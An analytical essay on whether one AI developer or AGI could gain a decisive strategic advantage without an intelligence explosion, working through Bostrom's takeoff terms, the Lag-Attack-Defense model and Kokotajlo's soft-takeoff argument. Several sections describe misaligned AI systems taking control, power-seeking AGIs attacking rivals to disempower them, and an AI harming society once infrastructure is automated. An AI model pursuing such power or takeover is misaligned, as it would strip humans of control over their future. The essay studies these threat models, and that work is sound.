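# Could one AI developer become dominant without an intelligence explosion?

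## Takeoff speed and the number of winners

A small number of companies build frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. They compete for customers, researchers and compute, the processing capacity (chiefly AI chips in data centres) needed to train and run these models. Economists and regulators ask whether that competition will last. Writers on AI risk have long asked the larger question of whether power will end up with many actors or with one if AI goes far beyond human ability.

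One developer might become dominant even if AI improves gradually, through the economics of the market, ownership of compute or the backing of a government. The usual answer is that the outcome depends on how fast AI improves. If progress is fast enough, the first project to cross some threshold leaves its rivals behind before they can react, and if progress is slow, the rivals keep up and nobody wins outright. The claim about fast progress is fairly solid, but it doesn't imply that slow progress would prevent a single developer from winning.

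### Bostrom's terms

Much of the vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). In his account, takeoff begins when a machine roughly matches an individual human in general reasoning and ends when it vastly exceeds the combined intellectual capability of humanity. He sorted takeoffs into fast (minutes to days), moderate (months or years) and slow (decades or centuries). Two categories are enough for this question. A fast takeoff lasts days to months, and a slow takeoff lasts years or longer with no sudden jump in capability.

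An intelligence explosion is a mechanism that could make a takeoff fast. AI systems do the work of building better AI systems, which then do that work better still. Bostrom writes the rate of improvement as a ratio:

dI/dt = O / R

Here I is the system's intelligence, O is the "optimization power" (the quality-weighted design effort that goes into improving the system), and R is its "recalcitrance", or how hard it is to improve. At first human engineers supply most of O. Past a point that Bostrom calls the crossover, the system supplies most of it. If the system then supplies all of O, so that O equals I, and R stays at a constant k, the equation becomes dI/dt = I/k and intelligence grows exponentially. If R instead falls as I rises, growth is faster than exponential. In Bostrom's example of that case, a system that had been doubling in capability every 18 months completes its first doubling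 after the crossover in 7.5 months, and is a thousand times as capable within 17.9 months. He meant these curves as illustrations and conceded that nobody knew how R behaves near human level.

Bostrom says an actor has a decisive strategic advantage when its lead, in technology and in other things, is "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". An actor could have this advantage and choose not to use it. If the actor used it to suppress every rival, the result would be a singleton, which Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, had already defined as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy, and it effectively controls the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a single superintelligent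 machine, and the people living under it might still pursue conflicting aims. *Superintelligence* uses the United States between 1945 and 1949 to illustrate the difference between having the advantage and using it. The United States was the only nuclear power and may have been in a position to achieve a decisive military advantage, but it did not turn its monopoly into a world government.

The looser terms "unipolar" and "multipolar" describe outcomes shaped by one dominant actor and by several actors, respectively. A singleton is an extreme kind of unipolar outcome.

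### From speed to a single winner

The derivation compares the length of a takeoff with the gap between the start of the first project's takeoff and the start of the second's. If the takeoff is shorter than the gap, the first project finishes before the second starts, and for a while it faces opponents no smarter than humans. If the takeoff is longer, the two projects' takeoffs overlap.

Bostrom looked at six technology races between the United States and the Soviet Union to see how far a leading project tends to be ahead of the next. The second country followed the first by 49 months with the fission bomb, about one month with human spaceflight, and 60 months with missiles that carry several independently aimed warheads. He concluded that lags of a few months to a few years are typical of strategically important projects. A takeoff lasting days would almost always finish within such a lag,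 but one lasting decades would not.

This example assumes a six-month gap between the first project and the second, and a takeoff that multiplies capability a thousandfold at a steady exponential rate. If the takeoff lasts T months, where T is greater than six, the first project is 1,000^(6/T) times as capable as the second.

| Length of takeoff | Second project when the first finishes | First project's advantage in capability |
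| --- | --- | --- |
| One month | Has not started; five months to go | At least 1,000 times |
| One year | Halfway through in time | About 32 times |
| Five years | Nine-tenths of the way through in time | About 2 times |

The leader is ahead by the same amount of time in every row. With a one-month takeoff, the leader finishes five months before anyone else begins. With a five-year takeoff, the two projects overlap for four and a half years, and the leader ends up about twice as capable as the follower. Whether that is enough to dominate depends on facts that the calculation leaves out, such as how many chips each side has and whether third parties support the weaker one.

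Growth during a takeoff need not be steady. In an example from Bostrom, a takeoff lasts a year, with nine months to the crossover and then three months of explosive growth. The leader is six months ahead, so it finishes in month 12, while the follower will not reach the crossover until month 15. The leader therefore has a decisive strategic advantage even though the two takeoffs overlapped. The same can happen in a five-year takeoff if the crossover comes at month 57 and the finish at month 60, since the follower is again three months short of the crossover when the leader finishes. The outcome depends on how steep the final growth is relative to the gap between the two. This result does not support a case for dominance under gradual progress, because it depends entirely on the explosive finish.

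Even in a fast takeoff, the leader must keep its system to itself, or at least keep control of it, during the months when it has no rival if it is to become dominant. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, a reading guide to Bostrom's book, suggests that a project will sell its product or hoard it depending on which is obviously better in the circumstances. Her example is a lone inventor of writing, who probably should not have hoarded it to seize power alone.

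With those conditions met, a takeoff shorter than the gap is sufficient for one winner, but the derivation doesn't show that it is necessary. A five-year takeoff would rule out only this mechanism, and another could still produce a single winner. Grace notes that a gap can also open because one project grows consistently faster than the others for a time. If two developers start level, and one doubles its capability every 12 months while the other takes 16, the first will be four times as capable after eight years without either having made a sudden jump. The hard part is explaining why the difference in growth rates would persist when the slower developer can copy, hire and buy.

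Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued against a single winner in a passage he contributed to Grace's post. He wrote that new technologies normally spread because inventors sell or lease them, since a technology is worth more when more people use it, and that a small group with better tools still does research more slowly than the rest of the world combined. Anyone who predicts a decisive advantage therefore has to explain how AI differs from other technologies. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete everyone else. In the discussion below the post, he added that even this would leave the team with a modest fraction of world output, so the figure is very rough. He thought an abrupt jump of that size was conceivable but unlikely.

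His arithmetic also allows a developer to become dominant through size. A developer with a budget of a hundred billion dollars would need a hundredfold rise in productivity rather than a 10,000-fold one, and a large enough share of the world's resources can substitute for a jump. Doubting the jump is therefore enough to answer the argument from speed, but a sceptic must also explain why no developer would accumulate such a share, or why one that did would lose it.

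### Slow scenarios with one winner

Not many people have described a slow takeoff that ends with one winner. In 2021 Clarke and Martin sorted seven well-known scenarios of AI takeover, by which they meant that AI systems with goals undesirable by human standards come to make the most consequential decisions about the future. They used three variables:

- Speed: whether capability jumps suddenly, much faster than past progress would lead one to expect.
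- Number of systems: whether a single AI system takes over, or many.
- Alignment: which unintended goals the systems pursue, and how they came to have them. Developers may have trained a system on a badly chosen objective, or the system may have picked up some different goal during training.

Fast scenarios mostly have one winner and slow scenarios several, but there is an exception on each side, so speed alone doesn't settle the number of winners. The fast exception is "Flash economy", a scenario by the researcher Andrew Critch, in which several systems become superintelligent within months of a breakthrough and eventually divide the Earth among themselves. Although this takeoff is extremely fast, it lasts longer than the gap between the leading system and the others, which leaves enough time for capabilities to spread between them.

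Four of the five slow scenarios, three by Christiano and one by Critch, involve many systems. In each, companies and governments hand over more and more work to AI systems whose goals are slightly or badly wrong, until people can no longer take back control. No single system or developer is responsible. The fifth is by Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who forecasts AI progress. In his scenario, many AI systems work across the economy, and progress is much faster than today but has no sudden jumps. One system manages to buy more hardware and put more effort into improving itself, so it does more research, pulls further ahead, and can eventually defeat all opposition.

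In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (DSA), Kokotajlo (2019) responded to people who expected AI to resemble the Industrial Revolution, with growth spread across many projects, rivals only slightly behind the leader, and coalitions forming to offset the leader's advantage. His reply depended on how much a given lead is worth when everything moves faster. He later wrote, in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, that one of his key arguments had an important flaw. The best-known scenario of a slow, unipolar takeover therefore started from reasoning that its author has partly withdrawn.

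It also includes an intelligence explosion. *Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios*, a wiki table of forecasters' positions, has separate columns for an intelligence explosion, a discontinuity (one project suddenly has much more advanced AI than everyone else combined) and a decisive strategic advantage. Christiano's row has the explosion without the other two, so a forecaster can expect an explosion without expecting a single winner. Kokotajlo's row has the explosion and the decisive advantage but no discontinuity. The economist Robin Hanson and the engineer Eric Drexler probably expect no explosion (the table has question marks here). Neither row has a decisive advantage, though Drexler's entry has a question mark there too.

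None of the wiki's five rows describes a decisive strategic advantage without an intelligence explosion. This is only weak evidence that the combination is impossible, but it does suggest that the people who thought hardest about takeoff were mostly thinking about self-improving AI, and spent less time on how a company could become dominant through ordinary competition.

### Three outcomes and four premises

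"One winner" can mean three different things. Clarke and Martin count AI systems. People worried about monopoly count firms, and people worried about world domination count whoever can overpower the rest, which may be a firm, a state or an AI system.

Dominance could refer to three outcomes. In the first, one firm permanently holds most of the frontier AI market. It could set prices and decide which customers get the best models, but it would still obey courts and pay taxes. In the second, a much stronger outcome, one actor can overpower the rest of the world, which Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage. In the third, a misaligned AI, one pursuing goals its developers and users did not intend, is in control.

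The first two outcomes are easy to confuse because the word "dominant" covers both. Grace points out that all the copies of an AI program could together be far more capable than the rest of humanity without conferring a strategic advantage, because different parties may control different copies. She considers this usual for a technology. If one company sold its AI to every bank, ministry and army on Earth, and each customer's copies worked for that customer, the company would be very rich, but the copies would be acting on behalf of much of society. The company could turn its sales into power only if it kept some control over the copies, such as the ability to withdraw or secretly redirect them, or kept its best systems for itself.

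An argument that reaches all three outcomes without relying on speed has four premises:

1. Something other than the speed of progress puts one developer ahead.
2. The lead lasts.
3. Market dominance becomes power over states.
4. That power passes to the developer's AI.

Lasting market dominance requires premises 1 and 2. The ability to overpower the world also requires premise 3. Control by a misaligned AI requires all four, and premise 4 includes the unstated condition that the AI receiving the power is misaligned. Each added premise lowers the probability. If each premise had even odds given the ones before it (made-up numbers), the chance would be one in four for market dominance, one in eight for world-level power and one in sixteen for control by the AI. Evidence for the first two premises, however good, does not change the probability of the third.

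There is also a reason to doubt premise 3. Bostrom remarks that a frontrunner may be especially exposed to expropriation, taxation or an antitrust break-up. Christiano, in the discussion under Grace's post, thought that an economically dominant firm would be much more likely to have its assets taken by force than to start seizing the world's resources without serious repercussions. On this view, a company that succeeds in the market becomes a target and needs protection that money alone may not buy.

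The premises describe only one route to each of the stronger outcomes. A state could gain a decisive strategic advantage through its own programme, without any firm becoming dominant. Misaligned AI could take control in a world of many developers, as it does in four of the five slow scenarios. Refuting premise 1 would therefore rule out one path to disaster but not these others. Government backing complicates premise 3, because if a state puts one developer ahead and keeps it there, the government rather than the company may hold the power over other states.

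## A model in which takeoff time does not decide the outcome

In *The Polarity Problem*, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model whether the future will hold one superintelligent AI or several. The gap between the first two projects affects the outcome in their model, as it does in the argument from speed, but the length of the takeoff does not. They posted the paper as a draft for feedback, and the Center for AI Safety's page on Simon Goldstein lists it without a journal. No later version seems to exist.

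The contestants in the model are AGIs, here meaning artificial general intelligences that plan strategically and seek power. They aren't companies, so the model bears directly on who could overpower whom and only indirectly on who dominates a market.

### Deriving the result

The Lag-Attack-Defense model has four quantities, all of them lengths of time:

- Takeoff time (TT) runs from the moment an AGI comes into existence until it is pursuing its goals autonomously and can plan and carry out an attack or a defence.
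- Lag time (LT) runs from the start of the leader's takeoff to the start of the follower's. It is the leader's lead.
- Attack time (AT) is how long an AGI needs, once its takeoff is over, to plan and carry out an attack.
- Defence time (DT) is how long it needs, once its takeoff is over, to plan and carry out a defence.

Takeoff in this sense can end before an AGI is far beyond human ability, so it may be shorter than takeoff in Bostrom's sense. In the model, an attack is any action that permanently disempowers an actor with no defence in place. An attack always works unless the target has finished its defence, in which case it always fails.

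Start the clock when the leader's takeoff begins. The leader can strike at TT + AT. The follower begins LT later, goes through a takeoff of the same length and then needs DT, so its defence is ready at LT + TT + DT. One actor wins exactly when

TT + AT < LT + TT + DT

Takeoff time appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves

AT < LT + DT

A one-week takeoff and a twenty-year takeoff give the same result if the other three times are the same. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein note that this contradicts Bostrom, who thought a takeoff with an explosive finish would favour the leader.

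The condition can be written as LT > AT − DT, which gives the lead the first actor needs. If an attack takes ten months and a defence takes four, the lead has to be more than six months. If a defence takes longer than an attack, the right-hand side is negative, so any lead is enough.

Some models of an AI race skip this step. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), for example, assumes that whoever first attains an AGI aligned with its own aims will dominate the second mover completely. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) doubt that the winner would gain that much. In the Lag-Attack-Defense model, the disagreement is about whether the lead is longer than AT − DT.

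### The numerical examples

Nobody knows the three remaining times, so the authors treat each one as a normally distributed random variable and calculate the probability that LT + DT − AT is above zero. They give two examples but no unit of time. The middle columns below follow from their figures if the three times are independent.

| Lag, attack and defence (means) | Standard deviations | Mean of LT + DT − AT | Its standard deviation | Probability of one winner |
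| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60, 6, 3 | 3, 1, 1 | 57 | 3.3 | About 1 |
| 15, 30, 3 | 3, 3, 1 | −12 | 4.4 | About 0.003 |

In the first example, the lead is ten times as long as the attack, and the follower has no chance. In the second, the attack takes twice as long as the lead, and the follower nearly always has its defence ready in time.

Both probabilities are extreme partly because the assumed uncertainty is small. If the standard deviations of lag and attack in the second example were 10 instead of 3, the probability of a single winner would rise from 0.003 to about 0.2. Wider distributions seem more appropriate, given how little anyone knows about these times.

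The authors also have a cruder method that needs only a ranking of the three times. One actor is sure to win if either lag or defence takes longer than attack. As an illustration, they assign probabilities to the six possible orderings for someone who is confident that the lag will be months, that attack and defence will take days, and that defence will take about half as long as attack. The probabilities of the orderings that guarantee a single winner add up to 0.92. This is a lower bound because a leader can also win when attack takes longest, as long as lag and defence together take longer than attack.

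They argue provisionally that both inequalities that favour the leader, DT > AT and LT > AT, are fairly likely. For the first, they cite cybersecurity research suggesting that attackers have the advantage when both sides invest little, because a defender that finds one of its own weaknesses has probably not found the one that the attacker found. With enough investment, the defender can find and repair most of its weaknesses, and the advantage may shift. This research seems a weak basis for DT > AT, since AGIs fighting for survival would presumably invest a great deal.

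### Letting the actors choose, and adding more of them

In the simplest version the leader attacks as soon as it can. The authors then drop this assumption and let each AGI weigh the possible outcomes. Let W be the value to the leader of a successful attack, F the value of a failed one, N the value of not attacking, and p the leader's estimate of its chance of success. It attacks when

p × W + (1 − p) × F > N

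or, equivalently, when p > (N − F) / (W − F). The authors expect W to be far above N, and N to be somewhat above F. If W is 100, N is 10 and F is 0, the leader attacks whenever it thinks its chance is better than 10%. They conclude that leaders will almost always attack, and followers will almost always defend, unless a failed attack carries a substantial penalty.

That ranking suits an AGI that wants control of the future and expects its rivals to get in the way, but it suits a company less well. A firm that already makes enormous profits might put N at 80, and would then need a better than 80% chance of success for an attack to be worthwhile.

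Letting the follower attack as well changes little, because its attack works only if LT + AT < DT, and it has no defence against the leader while it prepares. Uncertainty about who is ahead matters more. An AGI that knows the gap is six months, but thinks it is equally likely to be leading or trailing, has good reason to defend first.

More competitors also make a single winner less likely. The attacker has to divide its resources, which lengthens each attack, and it has to meet the condition AT < LT + DT separately for every rival. Each rival is also a potential attacker, so defending becomes more attractive. If a leader had an independent 90% chance of defeating each of five rivals, it would have only a 59% chance of defeating all five. The chances would not be independent if the rivals ran similar software, because the leader might then be able to exploit the same weakness in all of them.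 The authors therefore expect a more varied population of AGIs to be harder to defeat.

They keep the assumption that AGIs can't avoid conflict by bargaining. Following the political scientist James Fearon, they argue that fighting can be rational when the parties have private information they would misrepresent, or can't trust each other to keep an agreement. A follower that makes concessions has no guarantee that the leader won't attack afterwards. They allow that a leader with much to gain from trade might keep a bargain, which would make several survivors more likely. The assumption is harder to defend for companies and governments than for AGIs, because they already have courts, contracts and treaties, however imperfect, to hold each other to agreements.

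### How speed comes back in

The algebra is right, but takeoff time cancels only because the model gives both AGIs the same takeoff time. If the takeoff times differ, the leader needs AT < LT + DT + (follower's takeoff time − leader's takeoff time). Suppose the follower learns from the leader and completes its takeoff in 10% less time. That saves about three days in a one-month takeoff and six months in a five-year takeoff, enough to erase a six-month lead. The follower could also be slower, for instance if it accepts safety constraints. In either case, a longer takeoff gives differences more time to build up.

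Slow progress probably also lengthens attack time. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that AGIs which are very advanced at the end of takeoff will attack and defend faster, but they also give an example in which scarce resources slow both down. Attack initially takes 100 units of time and defence takes 50, and the follower lags by 51, so the leader wins by one unit. If scarcity makes attack and defence take 50% longer while the lag stays the same, attack takes 150 units and defence takes 75, so the follower survives. The lead the first actor needs rises from 50 to 75, and slower progress could have the same effect.

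The speed of progress can decide the outcome even though takeoff time does not appear in the formula, because capability can keep growing during the attack. As an invented example, suppose an attack would take twelve months of work and a defence six at the capability an AGI has when its takeoff ends, and that the work speeds up in proportion to capability. If capability doubles every month, the attack takes about 3.2 months and the defence about 2.4, so the leader needs a lead of just under a month. If capability doubles once a year, the attack takes about 9.1 months and the defence about 5.2, so the leader needs a lead of about four months. A leader two months ahead would therefore win in the fast case and fail in the slow one.

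The effect disappears if defence takes longer than attack, because any lead is then enough. It also disappears if slower progress lengthens the lead in the same proportion as the time needed for attack and defence. The model leaves open whether a lead does lengthen in this way or shrinks as others catch up.

Takeoff speed matters more directly if attacks succeed only with some probability. For this case, the authors suggest borrowing a simple formula from the economics of conflict, which gives the leader a chance of C₁ / (C₁ + C₂), where C₁ and C₂ are the two sides' capability or compute. In the earlier example of a six-month gap and thousandfold growth, the leader has a 97% chance after a one-year takeoff but only 67% after a five-year one, because its advantage in capability is much smaller. The authors concede that the shape of the takeoff matters under this approach.

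The follower in the model can do nothing until its own takeoff is complete, but governments and human engineers can act sooner. If they can prepare an adequate defence within 24 months of the start of the leader's takeoff, a leader that needs three months to attack will succeed after a six-month takeoff and fail after a five-year one. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein mention that humans might have a head start on defence, but they treat it as a reduction in DT, which obscures the fact that the head start depends on takeoff time. They also say that the model fits conflicts between AGIs and people poorly, since lag and takeoff time have no natural meaning for human actors.

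Governments could also use the extra time to attack the project. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) points out that states could use coercion or military force to stop a project if they see early where it is heading. It also says that a decisive military advantage requires an extremely rapid or discontinuous leap in military capability. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that states have started preventive wars when they feared a rival's decisive advantage. It gives reasons to doubt that they would do so over AI, but says the danger would be greatest if the other side's systems were visibly undergoing an intelligence explosion. A slow takeoff would therefore give governments more time to act, but they might see less need to.

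The authors also assume that any AGI can improve itself recursively and will do so if able, so they expect the survivors to become superintelligent eventually. The model therefore doesn't describe a world without an intelligence explosion. The inequality doesn't use this assumption, but a lasting victory may require something like it. If the winner's abilities grew only slowly, it would have to keep suppressing new challengers for years without being much more capable than they were.

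### Fewer competitors, longer lag

A monopoly could affect the outcome through the lag time between AGI projects. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue that this lag shrinks as the number of projects grows, because new projects fill the gaps between existing ones. They add that unpredictable jumps in capability could widen the lag.

If nine projects would begin takeoff at even intervals over two years, the leader has a three-month lead. If only three remain, evenly spread over the same two years, the lead is a year. With an attack time of eight months and a defence time of two, the leader needs a lead of more than six months, so it fails against eight rivals but succeeds against two. This change does not require faster progress. If no other project remains, the leader can take as long as it likes over an attack without facing a rival AGI, though governments would still be an obstacle.

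The lag depends on how many projects are capable of reaching takeoff, which market share measures only loosely. A firm with 90% of sales has a lead of only one month if its closest competitor is a month behind. A monopoly lengthens the lag only if it drives others out of frontier research, and even then a state programme with no customers could keep the lag short. A developer with most of the world's compute might also be able to attack faster than its rivals, and they might take longer to build defences. The model gives both sides equal abilities, but according to its authors it could easily take separate times for each.

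All of this matters only when attack takes longer than defence. If defence takes longer, the leader wins even when it has many competitors, and a monopoly does not improve its chances against rival AGIs.

### One offensive capability may be enough

The AI researcher Kaj Sotala argued in *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)* (2016) that a decisive strategic advantage doesn't require a fast takeoff. He reasoned from capabilities rather than timing, saying that an AI needs some offensive capability that exceeds humanity's matching defence. People who picture a fast takeoff can take this for granted because they imagine a system far ahead in everything. An AI with only a small edge in one crucial area might also have the advantage, especially if attack is easier than defence. Sotala observed that ordinary economic growth has often given one attacker a temporary advantage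 over others.

Sotala later extended the argument in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* (2018), which introduced the term "major strategic advantage" for an advantage large enough to pose a catastrophic risk to society, a lower bar than world domination. His chapter *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* adds that capabilities of this kind could emerge anywhere between narrow AI and superintelligence.

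The 2016 post also gives the main limit on the argument, which is that an AI that depends on power stations run by people gains little by destroying the society that runs them. It must be able to rebuild afterwards, or else harm its opponents without harming what it needs. An AI that values the people now alive has fewer methods available and must be more capable to succeed. Vadim Kosoy pointed out in a comment on the post that the need to rebuild becomes less of an obstacle as more infrastructure is automated. A slow takeoff with widespread automation might therefore remove one of the protections people have at the start.

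If Sotala is right, a winner needs less general ability, but this doesn't explain why only one actor would have the crucial capability. If progress is gradual and several developers are close together, others may soon have the same capability, and defenders may have better tools as well. A developer would still need a lead in that area that lasted until it could use the capability.

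## What happens to a head start when progress is gradual

Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that an ordinary lead, kept private for a few years, could be enough to gain a decisive strategic advantage. He accepted his opponents' comparison with the Industrial Revolution, with progress 10 to 100 times faster, and still saw at least a 30% chance that one project or one AI would be able to gain such an advantage.

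### Thirty years at the industrial pace

Kokotajlo began with military history, using a scale from chess, where a player rated 400 points above another wins about 90% of the time. He guessed that, several times in the past 300 years, the strongest state was at least 400 points ahead of the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and a fighter plane could shoot down planes from 30 years earlier until it ran out of ammunition. He concluded that a great power 30 years ahead of everyone else could have taken over the world. No power ever had that lead, because there were always a few near the front and they kept each other in check.

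If progress is ten times faster, three years bring as much change as 30 years did before. If it is a hundred times faster, that takes a little under four months. Leads of that length are fairly common in technology, so a project would need only a normal head start and some way of keeping it.

Kokotajlo thought leaks and spying would speed up much less than research, because the spies, employees and institutions would still be human. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb. He also thought a project could live off investors or a parent company for about five years without selling anything that rivals could copy. At the time, the AI company DeepMind was costing its parent about a billion dollars a year. England's laws to keep its early industrial technology at home failed because spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out blueprints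 and expertise, but secrets leak much more from a whole economy than from one company.

In Kokotajlo's scenario, the leading companies "go quiet", meaning they keep using public research but stop sharing their own. The first company is a year ahead of the second, but spying, sales and leaks cut this lead to six months midway through. Kokotajlo compared those six months to 15 to 150 years of the industrial era, which implies that progress is 30 to 300 times faster. He had assumed it would be 10 to 100 times faster, which would make six months equal to 5 to 50 years. Much of that range falls short of the 30 years he needs.

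The historical comparison is also favorable to AI developers. A state with ships 30 years ahead of everyone else's also had the shipyards and crews to use its lead. A developer might be ahead only in software, and would have to turn that into a military advantage.

### Public and private ideas

Critics had told Kokotajlo that one project could take over only if it innovated faster than the rest of the world combined. He answered with a toy model. Each project discovers ideas and chooses whether to publish them or keep them private. It can use only the public ideas and its own private ones. The project with the most private ideas is therefore ahead, even if the others together discover far more.

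Suppose there are 1,000 public ideas. The leader has 100 private ideas and each of nine rivals has 10, so the leader can use 1,100 ideas and each rival can use 1,010. If a project's rate of discovery is proportional to the number of ideas it can use, the leader makes about 9% more discoveries than each rival. The nine rivals together discover about eight times as much as the leader, but as long as everyone keeps their new ideas private, the leader's lead in ideas over each of them still grows.

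The rivals could pool their ideas. Kokotajlo replied that a research-sharing coalition is harder to hold together than an embargo, because AI research depends on a few very good people talking face to face. He added that a successful coalition would amount to another project, so one project would still win. He concedes a good deal with that second point, because if a coalition of nine firms overtakes the leader, no single developer has become dominant.

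A developer that keeps its ideas private can also lose income, while a rival that sells its innovations can reinvest what it earns. The developer loses less if it can sell access to a model without revealing how it trained the model.

### A lead in ideas and a lead in time

Kokotajlo later found that he had mistakenly treated a lead in ideas as a lead in clock time. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* defines the clock-time lead as the time the follower needs to gain access to as many ideas as the leader has now. If everyone innovates ten times faster, the same stock of private ideas gives the leader a clock-time lead one-tenth as long.

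Suppose the leader has 300 private ideas. At the industrial pace, the field produces 100 ideas a year, and all of them reach the follower.

| Pace of the field | Lead that 300 private ideas provide | Lead needed for a decisive advantage | Private ideas in the lead needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 ideas a year | 3 years | 30 years | 3,000 |
| 1,000 ideas a year | About three and a half months | 3 years | 3,000 |
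| 10,000 ideas a year | About 11 days | About three and a half months | 3,000 |

The original argument assumed that faster progress shortens the lead a project needs, but not the lead it has. Both shrink together, so the leader still has a tenth of the private ideas it needs. Kokotajlo argued that if the leader produces only a small fraction of general progress, then, other things being equal, keeping a three-year lead throughout a soft takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year lead in the twentieth century.

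He compared the projects to two identical cars accelerating up a ramp onto a highway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows as they speed up, but the second car is still three seconds behind when they reach the highway. Similarly, if all projects keep all their ideas private, the leader stays ahead by the same amount of time, because each project has to work out for itself what the others have already discovered.

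Suppose that 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public discoveries, which help its rival equally. As progress speeds up, the leader's lead in ideas still grows slightly, but its lead in time shrinks dramatically. If all new ideas were public, the lead in ideas would not grow at all, and the lead in time would halve each time the pace of progress doubled.

In a reply to a comment, Kokotajlo said the corrected argument led to nearly the opposite conclusion. The more a takeoff is spread across projects, the more this effect works against a decisive advantage, and he thought this spreading was a large part of what makes a takeoff soft. He still thought a decisive advantage was probably more likely than in earlier periods of acceleration, because spying and leaks would not speed up as much as the technology. Christiano also accepted that a major nation, though not a company, might pull far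 enough ahead to gain such an advantage.

### How much in-house progress is enough

A developer can pull ahead of the general pace of progress if it produces enough of that progress itself. Kokotajlo suggested that a corporation doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a multi-year takeoff would probably be doing enough. He didn't derive the figure, but the toy model allows a rough check.

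Suppose the leader starts with 300 private ideas and keeps all its new ones private, while everyone else publishes everything. At the industrial pace of 100 discoveries a year, a leader that makes 30% of them leaves the follower with 70 new ideas a year, so a 30-year lead is 2,100 ideas. To build that lead, the leader needs 1,800 more private ideas, which it will have once the field has made 6,000 discoveries.

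| Leader's share of discoveries | Discoveries before the lead is decisive | Time at 10 times the industrial pace | Time at 100 times |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 24,000 | 24 years | 2.4 years |
| 30% | 6,000 | 6 years | About 7 months |
| 50% | 2,400 | 2.4 years | About 3 months |

So 30% could be enough in a takeoff of a few years if progress is towards the faster end of Kokotajlo's range. At ten times the industrial pace, the leader's 300 ideas would at first put it only about five months ahead, and it would take six years to extend that lead to three years.

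The result depends heavily on the assumption that rivals publish everything. If the leader makes 30% of the discoveries and its closest rival makes 20%, each keeps its own private, and the remaining 50% are public, the leader gains only 10 ideas on that rival for every 100 discoveries. A decisive lead then takes 18,000 discoveries, or 18 years at ten times the industrial pace. The leader therefore needs a much larger share than its closest rival, as well as a large share of the total.

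The check also treats all ideas as equally hard to find. Kokotajlo said in the comments that he believed later ideas are harder to find but hadn't modelled this. It would probably help the follower, since the leader would reach the harder ideas first. On the other hand, the check holds the leader's share constant, whereas in Kokotajlo's model a project with more ideas also discovers new ones faster.

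### Whether private progress is a growing share

No developer seems to publish the figure that matters here, which is its private share of all the progress relevant to power. There are better figures on how much of a developer's research its own AI does, but they don't measure that share. If every developer automated its research equally, AI could do all the work without changing any developer's share.

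In September 2026, Anthropic introduced a prototype "R&D Automation Index", which its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents as a way for the public to see how far AI is building its own next version. The index uses a scale by the research organisation Epoch AI, described in Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*, that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human in the loop). At AL3, AI "collaborates" by doing large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. By this measure, Anthropic's Claude models led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Over 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

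Anthropic made these ratings itself, using internal records such as Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledged there is no standard method and that using AI to judge AI-generated work is risky. Even if the ratings are right, they don't show how much Claude speeds up research. The tasks it leads could be the easier ones, and people can slow down the rest. According to The Decoder, human code review had already become a bottleneck at Anthropic.

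People also disagree about how much more productive researchers must become before overall progress doubles. Anthropic estimated in spring 2026 that doubling progress would take roughly ten times the productivity boost it was then observing. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* interpreted this as speeding up staff's work about 40-fold, and guessed that fivefold would be enough.

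In November, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated the overall pace of progress at Anthropic after having staff there for eleven weeks, with access to internal data and about fifteen interviews. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines benchmark results into one number, have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

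According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty, and was confident that faster growth in compute was not the cause. AI alone would then have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the earlier one. METR gave little weight to informal polls in which employees said they worked up to 12 times faster. It also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify, so it may exaggerate real improvement, and that progress in the baseline period may have been unusually slow.

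Anthropic's earlier estimates were lower. It gave 1.7 times in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, the technical document released with that model. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the card for Claude Opus 5.5 gave at least 1.5 times. METR's figure is higher than the Haiku card's because it includes newer models that Anthropic has not released.

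A lead, though, depends more on Anthropic's speed relative to its rivals than on its speed relative to its own past. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR estimated a speedup of 1.4 times when it included models from all developers. If Anthropic and the field were improving at the same rate before, and both estimates are right, Anthropic would gain half a year of old-pace progress on the field each year, or about four months at the field's new pace. That would be a substantial gain, but METR offered two other explanations for the difference: Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models. Neither would mean that Anthropic's share of progress is growing. Rivals also have their own coding agents, and OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026)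 covers how they are speeding up research at OpenAI.

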